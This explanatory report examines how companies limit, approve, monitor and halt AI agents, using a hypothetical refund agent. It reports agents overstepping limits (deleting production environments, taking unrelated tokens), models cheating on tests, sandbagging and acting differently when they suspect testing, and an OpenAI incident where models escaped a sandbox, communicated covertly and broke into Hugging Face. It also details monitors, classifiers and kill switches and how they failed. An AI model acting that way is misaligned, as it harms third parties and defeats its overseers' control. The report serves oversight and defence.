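The business owner would think of the car-rental firms that went 30 hours without their reservations. She would want to know whether anyone at PocketOS had accepted the risk that one command could cause such an outage. Probably nobody had, since it was easy to miss how much the token allowed.

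They would all have a point. A more cautious model, a separate copy, a narrower token or a delay would each have prevented the loss or made it easy to undo, so the case can't show which matters most. The case also became news because something went wrong. Other companies may have equally broad tokens that no agent has ever used, and nobody writes about those.

Amazon has had a public argument over the same question. In February 2026 the Financial Times reported that Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, had caused a 13-hour outage after engineers let it make changes on its own. Kiro had chosen to "delete and recreate the environment". It reportedly had an operator's permissions, and Amazon didn't then require a colleague to review such changes (The Decoder, *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system*). One senior employee told the Financial Times that this outage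 and a second one were "small but entirely foreseeable" (The Decoder).

Amazon replied that the cause was "user error", specifically misconfigured access controls, not AI. It said the December 2025 disruption affected one cost-reporting service in one of its 39 regions and could have happened with any developer tool or a manual change. The company called the report of a second outage entirely false.

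Amazon's explanation and the newspaper's could both be true. The misconfigured role explains why Kiro was able to delete the environment, but not why it did that instead of making a smaller repair. Amazon sells Kiro, so it has a reason to prefer an explanation that doesn't blame the agent. Still, its remedy follows from its diagnosis. It now requires peer review for production access, a control that works whether a bad change comes from an agent or an engineer.

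### Why test results may not carry over

The figures on cheating and sandbox escapes come from tests, but the retailer needs to know what will happen in live use, where the tools and data differ. In most of Anthropic's scenarios, a model had to break out to succeed. The refund agent can finish almost every request with the access it already has, so it might overstep far less often than 3.1% of the time. It could also do worse, because live systems contain things testers didn't think to include, such as a forgotten token.

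The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, found quite different rates of cheating with CheatBench, which counts how often models take forbidden shortcuts. In IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’*, Claude Opus 5.5 has the lowest rate, 11%, followed by Muse Spark 1.3 at 39%. Any OpenAI model on that list must have cheated at least 39% of the time, yet four OpenAI models did better than Opus 5.5 in Gray Swan's tests. The two lists may cover different versions of the models, and they count different kinds of shortcut. Both put Opus 5.5 near the top and Grok near the bottom. A retailer can probably use them to identify very good and very bad models, but not to predict how often its own agent will cheat.

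A model may also behave differently because it suspects it is being tested. According to Help Net Security, Mythos 5.2 and Fable 5.2, which share an underlying model, expressed this suspicion more often than any other recent Claude model.

Mythos 5.2 is also the model that left the sandbox in only 3.1% of scenarios, so some of the improvement on Mythos 5 may have come from better recognition of tests. Nobody can yet say how much, because a model can consider that it may be in a test and still act as it would have anyway. Anthropic says that a model's suspicion of being tested makes its real-world behaviour harder to predict, and the company also relies on monitoring during training, transcripts of internal use, outside testers and study of the model's inner workings. According to Kumari, in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*, Anthropic wrote in its 2026 risk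 report that models in some scenarios recognised an evaluation and altered their behaviour, and that a model might deliberately do badly on a test of dangerous abilities.

Suspicion can make a model behave worse as well as better. In July 2026, during one of the AI Security Institute's cybersecurity evaluations, Mythos 5 attacked real people who had nothing to do with the task. It submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it (AI Security Institute, *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident*, 2026). The attempt did no harm.

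In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) re-created the situation in simulation to find out why. Mythos 5 often reasoned that its targets were simulated, and gave invalid reasons for thinking so. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. The researchers found similar results in models from other developers.

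The retailer therefore can't assume that tests show either the best or the worst of how a model will behave in live use. If a refund agent mistook an unusual but real customer for part of a test, it might be careless with her money.

Permission limits carry over from a trial to live use better than benchmark results do. A payment service that rejects refunds above $200 in a trial will also reject them in live use. But this assumes that the retailer knows what its credentials actually allow. PocketOS had a token with more access than the work required, and Amazon had a misconfigured role. A security officer who reads the intended permissions but never tests the credentials could be as wrong about live use as a developer who relies on a benchmark.

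### Instructions and allow-lists

A company can tell a model what not to do, or it can have other software refuse to do it. An allow-list takes the second approach. It is a short list of the systems, data and actions that an agent may use, and software outside the model blocks everything else. The refund agent's list could have five entries:

- read the record of the customer who has logged in
- read that customer's orders
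- read the refund policy
- refund up to $200 against one of those orders
- write to that customer

If the same five lines were written into the model's instructions, they would only make the model less likely to try anything else. Mantas Mazeika, a CheatBench researcher, told IT Brew that instructions such as "Do your own work" can sometimes keep cheating under control. But in the AI Security Institute's July tests, GPT-5.6 Sol raised concerns about prohibited actions and then carried them out, while Claude Mythos Preview recognised the rules but made exceptions for itself. The retailer most needs a limit when the model disregards its instructions, and the instructions can't provide one then.

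Companies seem to rely on allow-lists less than their own opinions would suggest. The security company Illumio surveyed 1,100 IT and security decision-makers, and most agreed that limiting what AI can access matters more than predicting every threat. But Help Net Security's *AI agent permissions are outrunning security* reports that when they had to name their two main controls for AI, only a quarter chose explicitly defining what an agent may do, fewer than chose any other control. Instructions and constraints built into the AI were among the most common choices, along with outside containment and human oversight.

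Seventy percent of the same respondents let AI make decisions and take actions that would have needed a person's approval a year earlier, and 62% agreed that they had deployed AI tools before setting up the right safeguards. Three in four had seen at least one AI-related security problem or warning sign in the past year. About a quarter reported that an agent had connected to a system without security approval, and similar shares reported that one had reached data it shouldn't have seen or started an action that nobody had approved.

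The ranking is weaker evidence than it looks. Respondents could name only two controls, so a company with a good allow-list may have named two others. Outside containment, which ranked near the top, also does some of what an allow-list does. Illumio sells software that contains intruders by restricting which systems can connect to each other, so it benefits if companies decide they need tighter limits. The survey also counts problems without testing whether allow-lists prevent them.

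Raghu Nandakumara, Illumio's vice president of industry strategy, says the gap exists because it is hard to define what a new agent should be allowed to do, and nobody wants to disrupt the work that made it useful. He says companies intend to tighten the agent's access once they understand it better, "but that day rarely comes".

His explanation contains the best reply to the security officers, that tight limits make an agent less useful. The IBM developers found this when they restricted their agents' tools. If a coding agent could open only the files that somebody had listed in advance, that person would already have done much of the agent's work.

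Some limits on an agent's permissions reduce its usefulness more than others. PocketOS's agent didn't need a token that covered the whole account, so a narrower one wouldn't have prevented any useful work. Removing all access to the hosting service would have been safer still, but then the agent couldn't have helped with hosting. Companies can usually remove the first few permissions with little loss of usefulness, but they lose more with each later one.

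Gradient Flow suggests that most of these controls are overhead for an agent that only reads, makes mistakes that do little harm, and works where someone can correct it before anyone acts. They become necessary once an agent can spend money, change important records, handle regulated data or produce something that a customer will act on unreviewed. The refund agent spends money and writes to customers, so it needs them. Its five-line list would also add little work for the retailer, apart from having a person handle the occasional large refund request, such as one for a $900 sofa.

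### Attempts and means

An agent does harm only if it attempts something harmful and has the means to carry it out. The attempt needn't be malicious, since the agent may have misunderstood its task or followed a fraudster's hidden instructions. Developers mainly try to reduce attempts, while security officers try to remove the means.

During the AI Security Institute's July tests, a set-up error made one model's task impossible. The model kept trying, ran code on an outside service and used it to try to reach the Institute's own evaluation systems. This set off an alert and did no damage, but the Institute says the attempt could have succeeded if those systems had been less secure. OpenAI's agents made a similar attempt the same month and broke into Hugging Face. Gradient Flow points out that the network isolation in that test was weaker than OpenAI had assumed.

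The expected loss is the number of attempts, times the share that succeed, times the average loss from each success. Suppose that a careless model would attempt 40 improper refunds of $5,000 a month and a careful one would attempt four. Suppose also that with a $200 limit in place, each attempt still gets $200 out. (All these figures are invented.)

| Expected loss per month | No limit on refunds | $200 limit |
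|---|---|---|
| Careless model, 40 attempts | $200,000 | $8,000 |
| Careful model, 4 attempts | $20,000 | $800 |

Here the limit cuts the loss by a factor of 25, compared with 10 for the better model. For routine mistakes, the better model helps more. Twenty wrong refunds a day at $60 each cost $36,000 in a 30-day month, and the limit barely reduces that loss. The retailer's biggest problem is the careless model's large refunds until it sets a limit, and then ordinary errors, which only the developers can reduce, so the security officer and the product developer could each be right about the same agent at different times.

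The multiplication is too simple in one respect, because attempts and means affect each other. A capable model can find means that nobody gave it. PocketOS's agent took a token from an unrelated file, and other models have broken out of the software meant to contain them. What an agent can reach therefore depends partly on how good its model is at finding such means.

An agent that can't finish its task within its permissions may also look for a way around those limits, as the model with the impossible task did. A company that tightens permissions therefore needs a model that will stop and report that it is stuck. A model that behaves well with broad access may not have met many obstacles yet.

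The AI Security Institute's account of the Mythos 5 attack supports the view that safety depends on both the model and its permissions. The Institute says that a test environment must prevent harm even when the model behaves unexpectedly, and it has strengthened its own environment. It also investigated the model's conduct as a contributing cause, because people increasingly leave such models to work unsupervised for long periods.

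To measure how much the model and its permissions each contribute to safety, researchers would have to vary both. They could give the same tasks to a careful and a careless model, run each with broad and with narrow permissions, and count the harmful actions attempted, the harm done and the tasks completed. They would need to count completed tasks because an agent with no permissions would do no harm but would also get nothing done. Gray Swan and Anthropic compared models, but their published rates don't show what would have happened with different permissions.

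If serious harm occurred once in 10,000 runs, such an experiment would need about 100,000 runs in each condition to produce ten cases, and the models might still identify the runs as a test. An easier method is to record every improper attempt in live use, including failed ones, and then work out what each would have caused under other permissions. Most companies aren't equipped to do this. In Illumio's survey, 84% of respondents claimed to see how AI systems access their data, but only 49% said they could see and audit every action an agent takes.

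Researchers could also run a long-term study comparing companies. Koyejo says nobody has yet done this kind of study on a large scale. They would need to know how many agents each company runs, which models the agents use, what they can access and how many incidents the company has had. Without the number of agents, a company with ten incidents among 10,000 agents would look worse than one with two among 20.

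A software company might not learn much from even a good study of refund agents. A coding agent often needs enough access to do serious damage, so its owner has to depend more on the model's judgement.

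## Does human approval make automated actions safe?

If an agent needs access that could do serious damage, its owner can grant it but require a person's approval before the agent uses it. Business owners and regulators often treat this approval as the safeguard. Many developers and security officers expect people to approve almost everything, including actions they should have stopped.

Business owners have good reasons to want a person to approve an agent's actions. Requiring approval is consistent with the spending limits they already set for staff. A reviewer may also have information the agent lacks, for example that the customer phoned yesterday to withdraw her complaint. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes human oversight as the safeguard every legal regime relies on, including the EU's data protection law and its AI Act.

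The sceptics' main objection is that people stop paying attention, as Eric Brandwine, a vice president at Amazon Security, argues in The Next Web's *Amazon says human-in-the-loop AI oversight is failing because humans stop paying attention*. Yet Amazon required peer review for production access after the Kiro outage, so it evidently still trusts human checks for some changes.

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, describe two ways attention fails. Approval fatigue sets in when people face so many requests that they stop looking closely at what they approve. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a system's suggestion even when it is wrong. Under the AI Act, overseers are expected to guard against automation bias, but Mitchell and colleagues argue that such rules do little to address whether people realistically can.

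### From approving every action to observing

How much a person has to approve depends on the agent's level of autonomy. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, written for the Knight First Amendment Institute, define five levels by the user's role, with the same names as in the Mills Review. Applied to the refund agent, they might look like this:

| Person's role | How a refund might work |
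|---|---|
| Operator | A clerk handles the refund and asks the agent to find the order |
| Collaborator | The clerk and the agent share the six steps, and either can take over |
| Consultant | The agent runs the case but asks the clerk's opinion, such as whether a photo shows real damage |
| Approver | The agent prepares the refund, and the clerk accepts or rejects it |
| Observer | The agent pays, and the clerk reads the log |

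Feng and colleagues treat autonomy as a design choice, separate from the agent's capability. The retailer could therefore run a very capable model and still keep a clerk as Approver.

IMDA draws on these levels for its four degrees of human involvement. The strictest requires a person to review and approve every action. The refund agent takes 12,000 steps a day, so reviewing a day's steps at 40 seconds each would take 133 hours. The loosest requires no approval, though someone may audit the agent's work afterwards. Companies seem to be moving in that direction, since 70% of respondents to Illumio's survey let AI take actions that had needed approval a year earlier.

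### Choosing approval points

A company has to choose its approval points, the steps at which an agent must wait for a person to agree. IMDA recommends them for high-stakes or irreversible actions and for unusual behaviour.

Severity is the easiest of these to turn into a rule. The retailer already plans to send refunds above $200 to a reviewer. Lowering the threshold to $100 would send 300 of the 2,000 daily requests to a reviewer.

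Reversibility is less helpful for deciding which of the refund agent's actions need approval. IMDA counts payments and outgoing messages as irreversible, and every request the agent handles ends with a message. If every irreversible action required approval, a person would again have to be involved in all 2,000 requests. Reversibility is more helpful for coding agents, because programmers can usually restore an earlier version of a file. In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), only 0.8% of nearly a million tool calls appeared irreversible, and about half of the calls were for software engineering.

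Unusual behaviour can be a warning sign even when the sum is small. The retailer's software could require approval when a customer requests a third refund in a month, or when the agent tries to open a system it doesn't normally use. Someone has to think of these patterns in advance, and a fraudster who learns the rules can avoid triggering them.

*A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) combines such rules into an approval gate that first blocks forbidden actions, then allows low-risk ones and sends everything else to a person. For the retailer, that could mean blocking any refund larger than the customer paid, allowing ordinary refunds up to $100, and requiring approval for the rest. Finer categories keep the gate from stopping safe actions, but somebody has to keep a longer list of rules up to date.

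### What Claude Code users approve

The most detailed figures on approval in ordinary work come from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. By default, it used to ask users before it ran a command or changed a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users accepted 93% of these requests, and its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) later reported 97%.

A high approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless, because most commands are harmless and a careful reviewer would approve nearly all of them too. Users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude presented for approval, so they were evidently willing to disagree, perhaps because a plan is easier than a line of code to compare with what they wanted.

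Sixty-two percent of users had also at some point switched off permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, the text commands that control a computer. A quarter of interactive sessions began with the checks off.

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that weak user review contributed to 105. In 80 of those, the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31, the agent's request for approval didn't make clear what the command would do to the files. The study covered only these reports, so it can't show how often automatic approval works well.

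Experienced users may supervise differently. Anthropic found that new users let Claude Code run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, rising to more than 40% among people who had used it about 750 times. But experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic thinks they had moved from approving each step to watching and stepping in when needed. That may be right, but people most often interrupted to supply technical context or corrections, and next most often because Claude was slow or doing too much. The number of interruptions is therefore weak evidence of how many dangerous actions users caught.

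In August 2026, Anthropic began replacing most of these requests with auto mode on several of its paid plans. The agent can usually read files, and edit those in the project, without a check. A second model, called a classifier, checks riskier commands and decides whether to block them. It receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions but not the agent's explanations, so those can't sway its decision. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user.

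### What reviewers miss

Anthropic tested human approval with 1,053 paid professional testers who were using Claude Code in a practice environment. Partway through each session, it replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused the command, while Claude Code's auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). Testers refused about 17% of the time early in a session but about 5% after 50 or more requests, which is consistent with fatigue.

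The testers stopped only six commands that auto mode allowed, so using both checks would have raised the number blocked only slightly, from 937 to 943.

The testers had no project of their own to lose, so they may have been less careful than they would be at work. Anthropic also benefits if customers let its agent run longer. Even so, a clearly dangerous command should be easier to spot than a refund that breaks one clause of a policy.

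In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people who did not work in software supervise an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. People who had to approve every action still let through 40% of those seven. One of the seven was a phone call to the airport to confirm a flight, which many users might welcome. Excluding that call, they let through 32% of the remaining six, which included reading private messages and permanently deleting an old timesheet.

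Another group first set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action, such as spending money. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules and then approved two-thirds of the excessive actions they were asked about. Yan added people to this group after random assignment had ended, so the comparison between groups is less reliable. All the groups reported a high sense of control, including this one, which blocked the least.

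People can be just as confident when they review finished work. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 programmers tasks to complete with a coding agent. The researchers warned them that the supplied checks covered only basic functions, and some of the agent's code contained defects that those checks didn't detect. The programmers missed 43 of 71 such defects, and in 34 of those 43 cases they rated their confidence at four or five out of five. They spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the defect and 5.8 minutes on those where they missed it.

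The people checking the agent's work seemed more careful after a visible failure, but only briefly. They caught 12 of 24 hidden defects when the previous task had visibly failed, and 1 of 11 when the agent had completed a task correctly in between. These numbers are small, but they suggest that people will check an agent less closely the better it usually performs.

### The refund reviewer's day

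Checking all 2,000 refund requests at 40 seconds each would take about 22 hours a day, the work of nearly three full-time clerks. Checking only the 300 above $100 would take 3 hours 20 minutes.

If 5.9% of those 300 requests were wrong, which is the agent's failure rate at 99% success per step, about 18 wrong requests would reach the reviewer each day. If she caught 80% of them, three or four would get through. If she caught 30%, 12 would, and if she caught 13.6%, as Anthropic's testers did, 15 would. The retailer's approval point and signatures would be the same in all three cases.

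Her catch rate also determines whether wider checking is worth the money. At $25 an hour, reviewing every request would cost about $556 a day. If the agent makes 20 wrong refunds a day at a total cost of $1,200, reviewers would have to catch about 46% of them to cover their own wages. (At a higher error rate, they could catch a smaller share and still break even.)

Requiring human approval for payments also fails to catch cases where the agent wrongly refuses a customer, because the agent then prepares no payment for anyone to review.

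### Clearer requests and checks on reviewers

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) examines whether clearer approval requests help. In one example, a user allows an agent to send only summary totals to an auditor. The agent copies the raw invoice data into a file and later asks to send that file to the auditor. The auditor is an approved recipient, so the request looks harmless unless the reviewer knows what is in the file. Similarly, a refund clerk might approve a reply to the right customer without noticing that it contains someone else's address.

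They gave 80 volunteers one of four versions of the approval screen. Each person judged 12 requests, half of them harmful.

| What the screen showed | Harmful requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| Exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| Details, the user's original instructions and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
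| The same facts, arranged to show the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. The difference between the last two screens could be due to chance. IMDA advises companies to keep requests short and avoid long logs, but a request can be too short, as the first row shows. A good request from the refund agent might include the refund amount, what the customer paid, the relevant policy clause and any earlier refunds on the order.

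Better screens still have drawbacks. If the retailer's reviewer behaved like these volunteers, she would reject about 17 more genuine refunds a day with the last screen than with the first. Hossain and colleagues note that the design in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) helped people find errors faster but also raised their false confidence.

The volunteers probably stayed more alert than a refund clerk would, because half the requests they saw were harmful. In Anthropic's experiment, people saw one dangerous request in a whole session and did far worse. The tasks differed too much to say how much of the gap is due to how often harmful requests appeared, but the clerk would see about one wrong request in 17, and fewer as the agent improved.

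IMDA therefore recommends auditing the reviewers. A company can track how often reviewers reject or change an action (the override rate) and how long they take to respond. Very few overrides or very quick responses may mean that reviewers are approving actions without checking them.

The override rate is hard to interpret alone, because a low rate can mean either that the clerk misses errors or that the agent makes few. A clerk who caught 30% of the 18 wrong requests would override about 2% of the 300, and so would a perfect clerk if only 2% were wrong. The retailer could distinguish these cases by planting false requests, as Anthropic did, with a safeguard to prevent any from being paid. Planting 100 errors would measure the catch rate to within about ten percentage points.

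A reviewer also needs the authority to refuse. Dan Leiva, who runs an AI advisory firm, says in TechTarget's *Human-in-the-loop shouldn't rubber-stamp decisions* that reviewers must be able to object without penalty. If the retailer judged its clerks only on how quickly they cleared the queue, they would have a reason to approve.

Mitchell and colleagues add that long use of automation can weaken the skills a reviewer depends on. They recommend rotating reviewers and training them to recognise fatigue. The retailer could also have its clerks handle some refunds from start to finish, which would keep them familiar with the policy but use up some of the time the agent saves.

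### Graded permissions and automated checks

Reviewers may pay more attention if they receive fewer requests. According to IMDA, the Chinese technology company Tencent sets different approval rules for different actions in CodeBuddy, a coding agent its engineers use. CodeBuddy can read files without approval. Permission to edit files lasts for one session, while permission for a shell command can be permanent for a project or command. CodeBuddy can ask again if a later command resembles an approved one but looks suspicious. It also explains complex commands, including any side effects, in plain language.

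IMDA gives no figures on whether this stops more harmful actions. Graded permissions also depend on the people who set them, and Claude Code's users often set them loosely. Among active users of its command-line version, 43% had rules that let the agent run any program in a language such as Python, which allows nearly everything. Auto mode ignores such rules. At the retailer, a clerk would take a similar shortcut by approving one refund for a regular customer and ticking a box to approve all her later ones.

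Automated checks aren't subject to fatigue as human reviewers are, but they still miss some dangerous actions. In an earlier test on 52 real cases in which Claude had overstepped, Anthropic's classifier missed 17%. In the cases it missed, it had usually detected the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to the action. For example, a user who asks an agent to tidy up some work hasn't necessarily agreed to let it overwrite the project's history. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

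Hossain and colleagues built a monitor that traces where the data in each file came from. It detected 89.2% of 120 violations. When they let it block actions, the share of harmful actions that one agent completed fell from 43.3% to 5.0%.

A check that only flags a problem leaves the decision with a person. In one of Yan's groups, a model reviewed each action and referred doubtful ones to the user. It referred all seven excessive actions, and users approved them 46% of the time. The retailer's software should therefore block what the policy clearly forbids, such as a second refund for the same item. When a customer says her sofa arrived damaged, a second model has no better evidence than the agent had, so a clerk may need to ask for a photo.

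### Delays

A delay gives people time to stop an action after the agent has decided on it. VentureBeat's *We keep talking about AI agents* describes an older scale of automation. At one level, the computer gives a person a limited time to veto an action before carrying it out. Railway's 48-hour delay on deletions gives its customers a similar chance to stop them.

The retailer could hold refunds above $100 for a day instead of having someone approve each one. The warehouse would then have time to report that a returned parcel was empty, but if nobody checks, the refund is paid. IMDA instead recommends denying the action when an approver can't be reached. That is safer for the retailer, but honest customers would wait longer whenever the reviewer was away.

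A delay also works better for money than for information. The retailer can hold the agent's reply for ten minutes while software checks it for other people's addresses, but it can't recall an address once the customer has read it.

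## Who may stop a system, and who answers for it?

A delay protects the retailer only if somebody notices a bad refund in time and can stop it. Suppose a clerk sees on a Friday evening that the refund agent has sent a dozen payments to the same bank account. She can reject the refunds in her own queue, but she can't switch off the agent. The product team can, and the security officer can cancel the payment credential. The head of customer service has gone home but will have to explain the loss on Monday.

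Developers, security teams and business owners disagree about who should decide whether to stop an AI system. Security teams want to stop it on suspicion, because an intruder can do a lot of damage while people discuss the evidence. Developers can often tell a harmless fault from a dangerous one, so they would rather look at the logs first. Business owners have to handle delayed refunds and pay for extra staff when a system is stopped, so they expect to be consulted. After a loss, each group can say that another had the information or the power to prevent it.

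### The warnings before the Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped from an isolated test environment and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. This happened during an evaluation of the models' cybersecurity abilities, not in a customer product, and OpenAI had reduced the models' safeguards for it. The model mainly responsible was a research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release. The company says the incident did not affect its customers' data.

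The case is therefore little evidence of how often a refund agent might do something similar. It is more useful as a record of how warnings move through a company. The dates below come from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and the company's technical report from the same day.

| Date | Who saw a sign | What they saw | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team | An agent using an improvised message board, and forbidden internet access | Training and testing continued |
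| 27 June | On-call responders | An alert about suspicious network activity, which they traced to a cybersecurity evaluation | They advised that the evaluation did not have to stop |
| 5 July | Incident responders and their leaders | Signs that someone had taken control of an internal software service | They took the service offline and repaired it, and evaluations resumed on 7 July |
| 17 July | OpenAI staff | Hugging Face's announcement of an intrusion, made the day before | They asked, as a customer, whether it had affected OpenAI's data |
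| 19 July | Security responders | Unusual account activity in research systems | They began stopping the evaluation about five and a half hours after the alert |
| 20 July | Both companies | The same stolen credentials in both investigations | OpenAI concluded that its own models were probably responsible |

About seven weeks passed between the first of these signs and the decision to stop the tests, although each group could have had a reasonable explanation for what it saw. OpenAI doesn't say how the team in late May interpreted the agent's behaviour or whom it told. Models often look for shortcuts in training, so the team may not have considered another one urgent.

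The responders on 27 June were looking at a test of hacking skills. Such tests are supposed to resemble attacks, so stopping them on suspicion alone would soon mean stopping all of them. However, according to OpenAI's technical report, the responders had also found that the agents were using a shared internal service as a message board, which was not part of the test. The company doesn't say why they let the test continue. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that the monitoring failed to alert the researchers running the evaluation. Those researchers could probably have judged best whether the agents were doing something unusual.

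On 5 July the leaders treated the incident as an intrusion into a piece of software, and by that standard the response was quick. Responders took the service offline the same day, cancelled the agents' credentials, and told the software's maker about the flaw the next day. But the leaders did not realise that the agents had found a way to communicate, or why that mattered. Repairing the service did not change the models, and on 8 July, the day after evaluations resumed, agents found a new way to reach the internet.

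By then, at least two groups inside OpenAI had seen the agents' messages. The company had the information it needed, but the leaders handling the incident either didn't receive it or didn't understand it.

When Hugging Face announced that autonomous AI agents had attacked it, OpenAI still thought of itself as a possible victim. Even the alert on 19 July did not seem related to the attack at first. The next day, OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored, and asked Hugging Face to replace them. Willison recounts in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that Hugging Face replied that it had already done so, and OpenAI realised that both companies were investigating the same incident.

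OpenAI concludes that this kind of behaviour doesn't always fit the usual categories of safety or security incident, so several specialist teams may need to examine it together. This is consistent with Orlikowski and Gash's finding among the consultants at Alpha that each group understood a new technology through its own work. Interests may also have mattered, because stopping the tests would have delayed research.

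The published evidence can't settle this. Nearly everything OpenAI has disclosed about the decisions before 7 July is its own account, because it asked the outside investigators, METR and Redwood Research, to examine only 7 to 13 July. OpenAI is also inconsistent about how much it blames itself. It wrote in the technical report that early signals "could" have triggered an earlier response, but in the summary that they "should" have.

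### How OpenAI made tests easier to stop

OpenAI's monitors now page researchers and security engineers when a model does something dangerous. After the most severe alerts, OpenAI expects these responders to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. On 27 June the evaluation continued because nobody thought it needed to stop, but if the new rule had applied, the responders would have needed evidence that the alert was false to keep it running.

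OpenAI also says its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the models broke into Hugging Face. That is plausible, although the company had by then used what it learned from the incident to improve the monitoring. But an earlier alert helps only if the people who receive it make a different decision. The alert on 27 June came two weeks before the break-in, and its recipients advised against stopping the test.

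NDTV's *OpenAI Builds A 'Kill Switch' To Stop Risky AI Model Work* reports a similar problem in September, when another research model got around its internet restrictions. The monitoring system detected this and a reviewer acknowledged the alert, but the run continued for about two and a half hours until someone shut it down by hand. OpenAI had expected the run to stop automatically, and when it didn't, people were confused about whether it should have. An automatic stop can evidently make people slower to act if they assume it would have worked in a real emergency.

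In November, OpenAI introduced Control Room, a central halt for its research systems. According to OpenAI's *Control Room*, the system stops a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. Raj (2026), in *Stopped in 35 secs*, explains that each research job has its own ID. Each time a job requests output from a model, the software running the model checks with Control Room whether the job may continue. Once a job is on the stopped list, it gets no more output, whatever its own code tries to do. If Control Room itself fails, no job gets output. OpenAI's customer products have separate controls for taking a model down.

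The 35 seconds start only when Control Room receives the instruction. A faster switch would not have cleared up the confusion in September about whether to use it, or changed the advice on 27 June.

OpenAI now also requires a model to pass safety reviews before wider use, and every research job that uses agents to have an approved safety case before it runs. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which OpenAI published in September, describes fully rigorous safety cases as an aim the company is still working towards. Even an imperfect safety case lets people agree in advance on what would be a reason to stop, which might have helped the responders on 27 June.

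OpenAI's revised response plan is supposed to specify who may pause an activity, isolate a system, notify others and approve a restart. The company has published this list of decisions, but not which role will make each one.

### When to pause the refund agent

The retailer can work out how likely a theft must be to justify pausing its agent. The agent saves $3,400 a day compared with clerks, or about $140 an hour. Under the owner's cap on refunds, a thief could take up to $15,000 an hour. If clerks can take over, an hour's pause is worthwhile whenever the chance of a theft in progress is above about 1% ($140 ÷ $15,000). Pausing at every alarm would save the retailer money even if 98 of every 100 alarms were false.

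On these figures, the clerk who notices the dozen payments should be able to pause the agent herself. An hour spent trying to reach the head of customer service could cost more than 100 needless pauses would. If no clerks are available to take over, customers will have to wait, but most can manage without $60 for another hour.

Restarting a system deserves more caution than stopping it. OpenAI stopped its evaluations in early July, and the models broke into Hugging Face after the tests resumed. The retailer could let any clerk pause the agent but require both the product team and the security officer to agree before it starts again. The product team can find out why the agent made the payments, and the security officer can check whether anyone has copied its credentials.

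A pause also has to block the agent's credential, because a thief who has copied it can keep using it from another computer after the agent is switched off. At OpenAI, responders had to stop the tests and also remove 22 administrator accounts that the models had created. The retailer's payment service could refuse every refund requested with the agent's credential until someone approves a restart. Like Control Room, this would work even if the agent ignored an instruction to stop.

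Some systems can't be stopped with so little harm. A hospital might do more harm by switching off an AI system that schedules emergency care than by letting it run for another ten minutes while its safety is in doubt. The hospital would need staff who could take over before it let many people stop the system. False alarms add up even at the retailer, so it should count them and improve its alarms. It shouldn't punish clerks who act on a false alarm, or they will wait until they are certain before stopping the system.

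### Who CISOs think will take the blame

Outsiders usually hold the company responsible for its AI system, as in the Air Canada case. OpenAI publicly took responsibility for the Hugging Face intrusion. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* reports that the Alabama attorney general's office subpoenaed OpenAI. Other state attorneys general asked OpenAI to preserve documents. A company still has to decide who inside it answers for the system.

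Many CISOs fear they will have to answer for AI systems. Trellix, which sells security software, surveyed 600 CISOs at companies with more than 1,000 employees and published the results in October 2026. According to Help Net Security's *Most companies count AI agents as insiders*, 92% said their accountability for insider incidents had grown that year, 69% worried about their own liability, and 74% said their board did not clearly understand the risk.

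Infosecurity Magazine cites a similar result from *The CISO Report 2026* by Splunk, which also sells security software. In that survey, 78% of CISOs were concerned about personal liability for security incidents, up from 56% the year before.

These figures cover more than AI agents. Splunk's figure covers security incidents in general. Trellix asked about insider incidents, and among companies that had any, people's carelessness or deliberate abuse accounted for 72% of incidents on average, while AI and other autonomous systems accounted for 28%. Both sponsors benefit if CISOs feel exposed and buy more protection. The surveys record what CISOs fear and don't show whom companies blamed after an agent caused a loss.

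### Four people who could answer for an agent

An ordinary company could assign responsibility for its AI agents to the business leader who approved them, the CISO, the product team, or a named owner for each agent. It makes little sense to hold someone responsible for a loss if they couldn't have known about the danger or done anything about it.

The head of customer service approved the refund agent, and the savings stay in her budget. She could have refused it or insisted on a lower limit. If she answers for the agent as she does for her clerks, she has a reason to think carefully before approving one. She may not know what the agent's credential allows it to do, but she could have asked beforehand.

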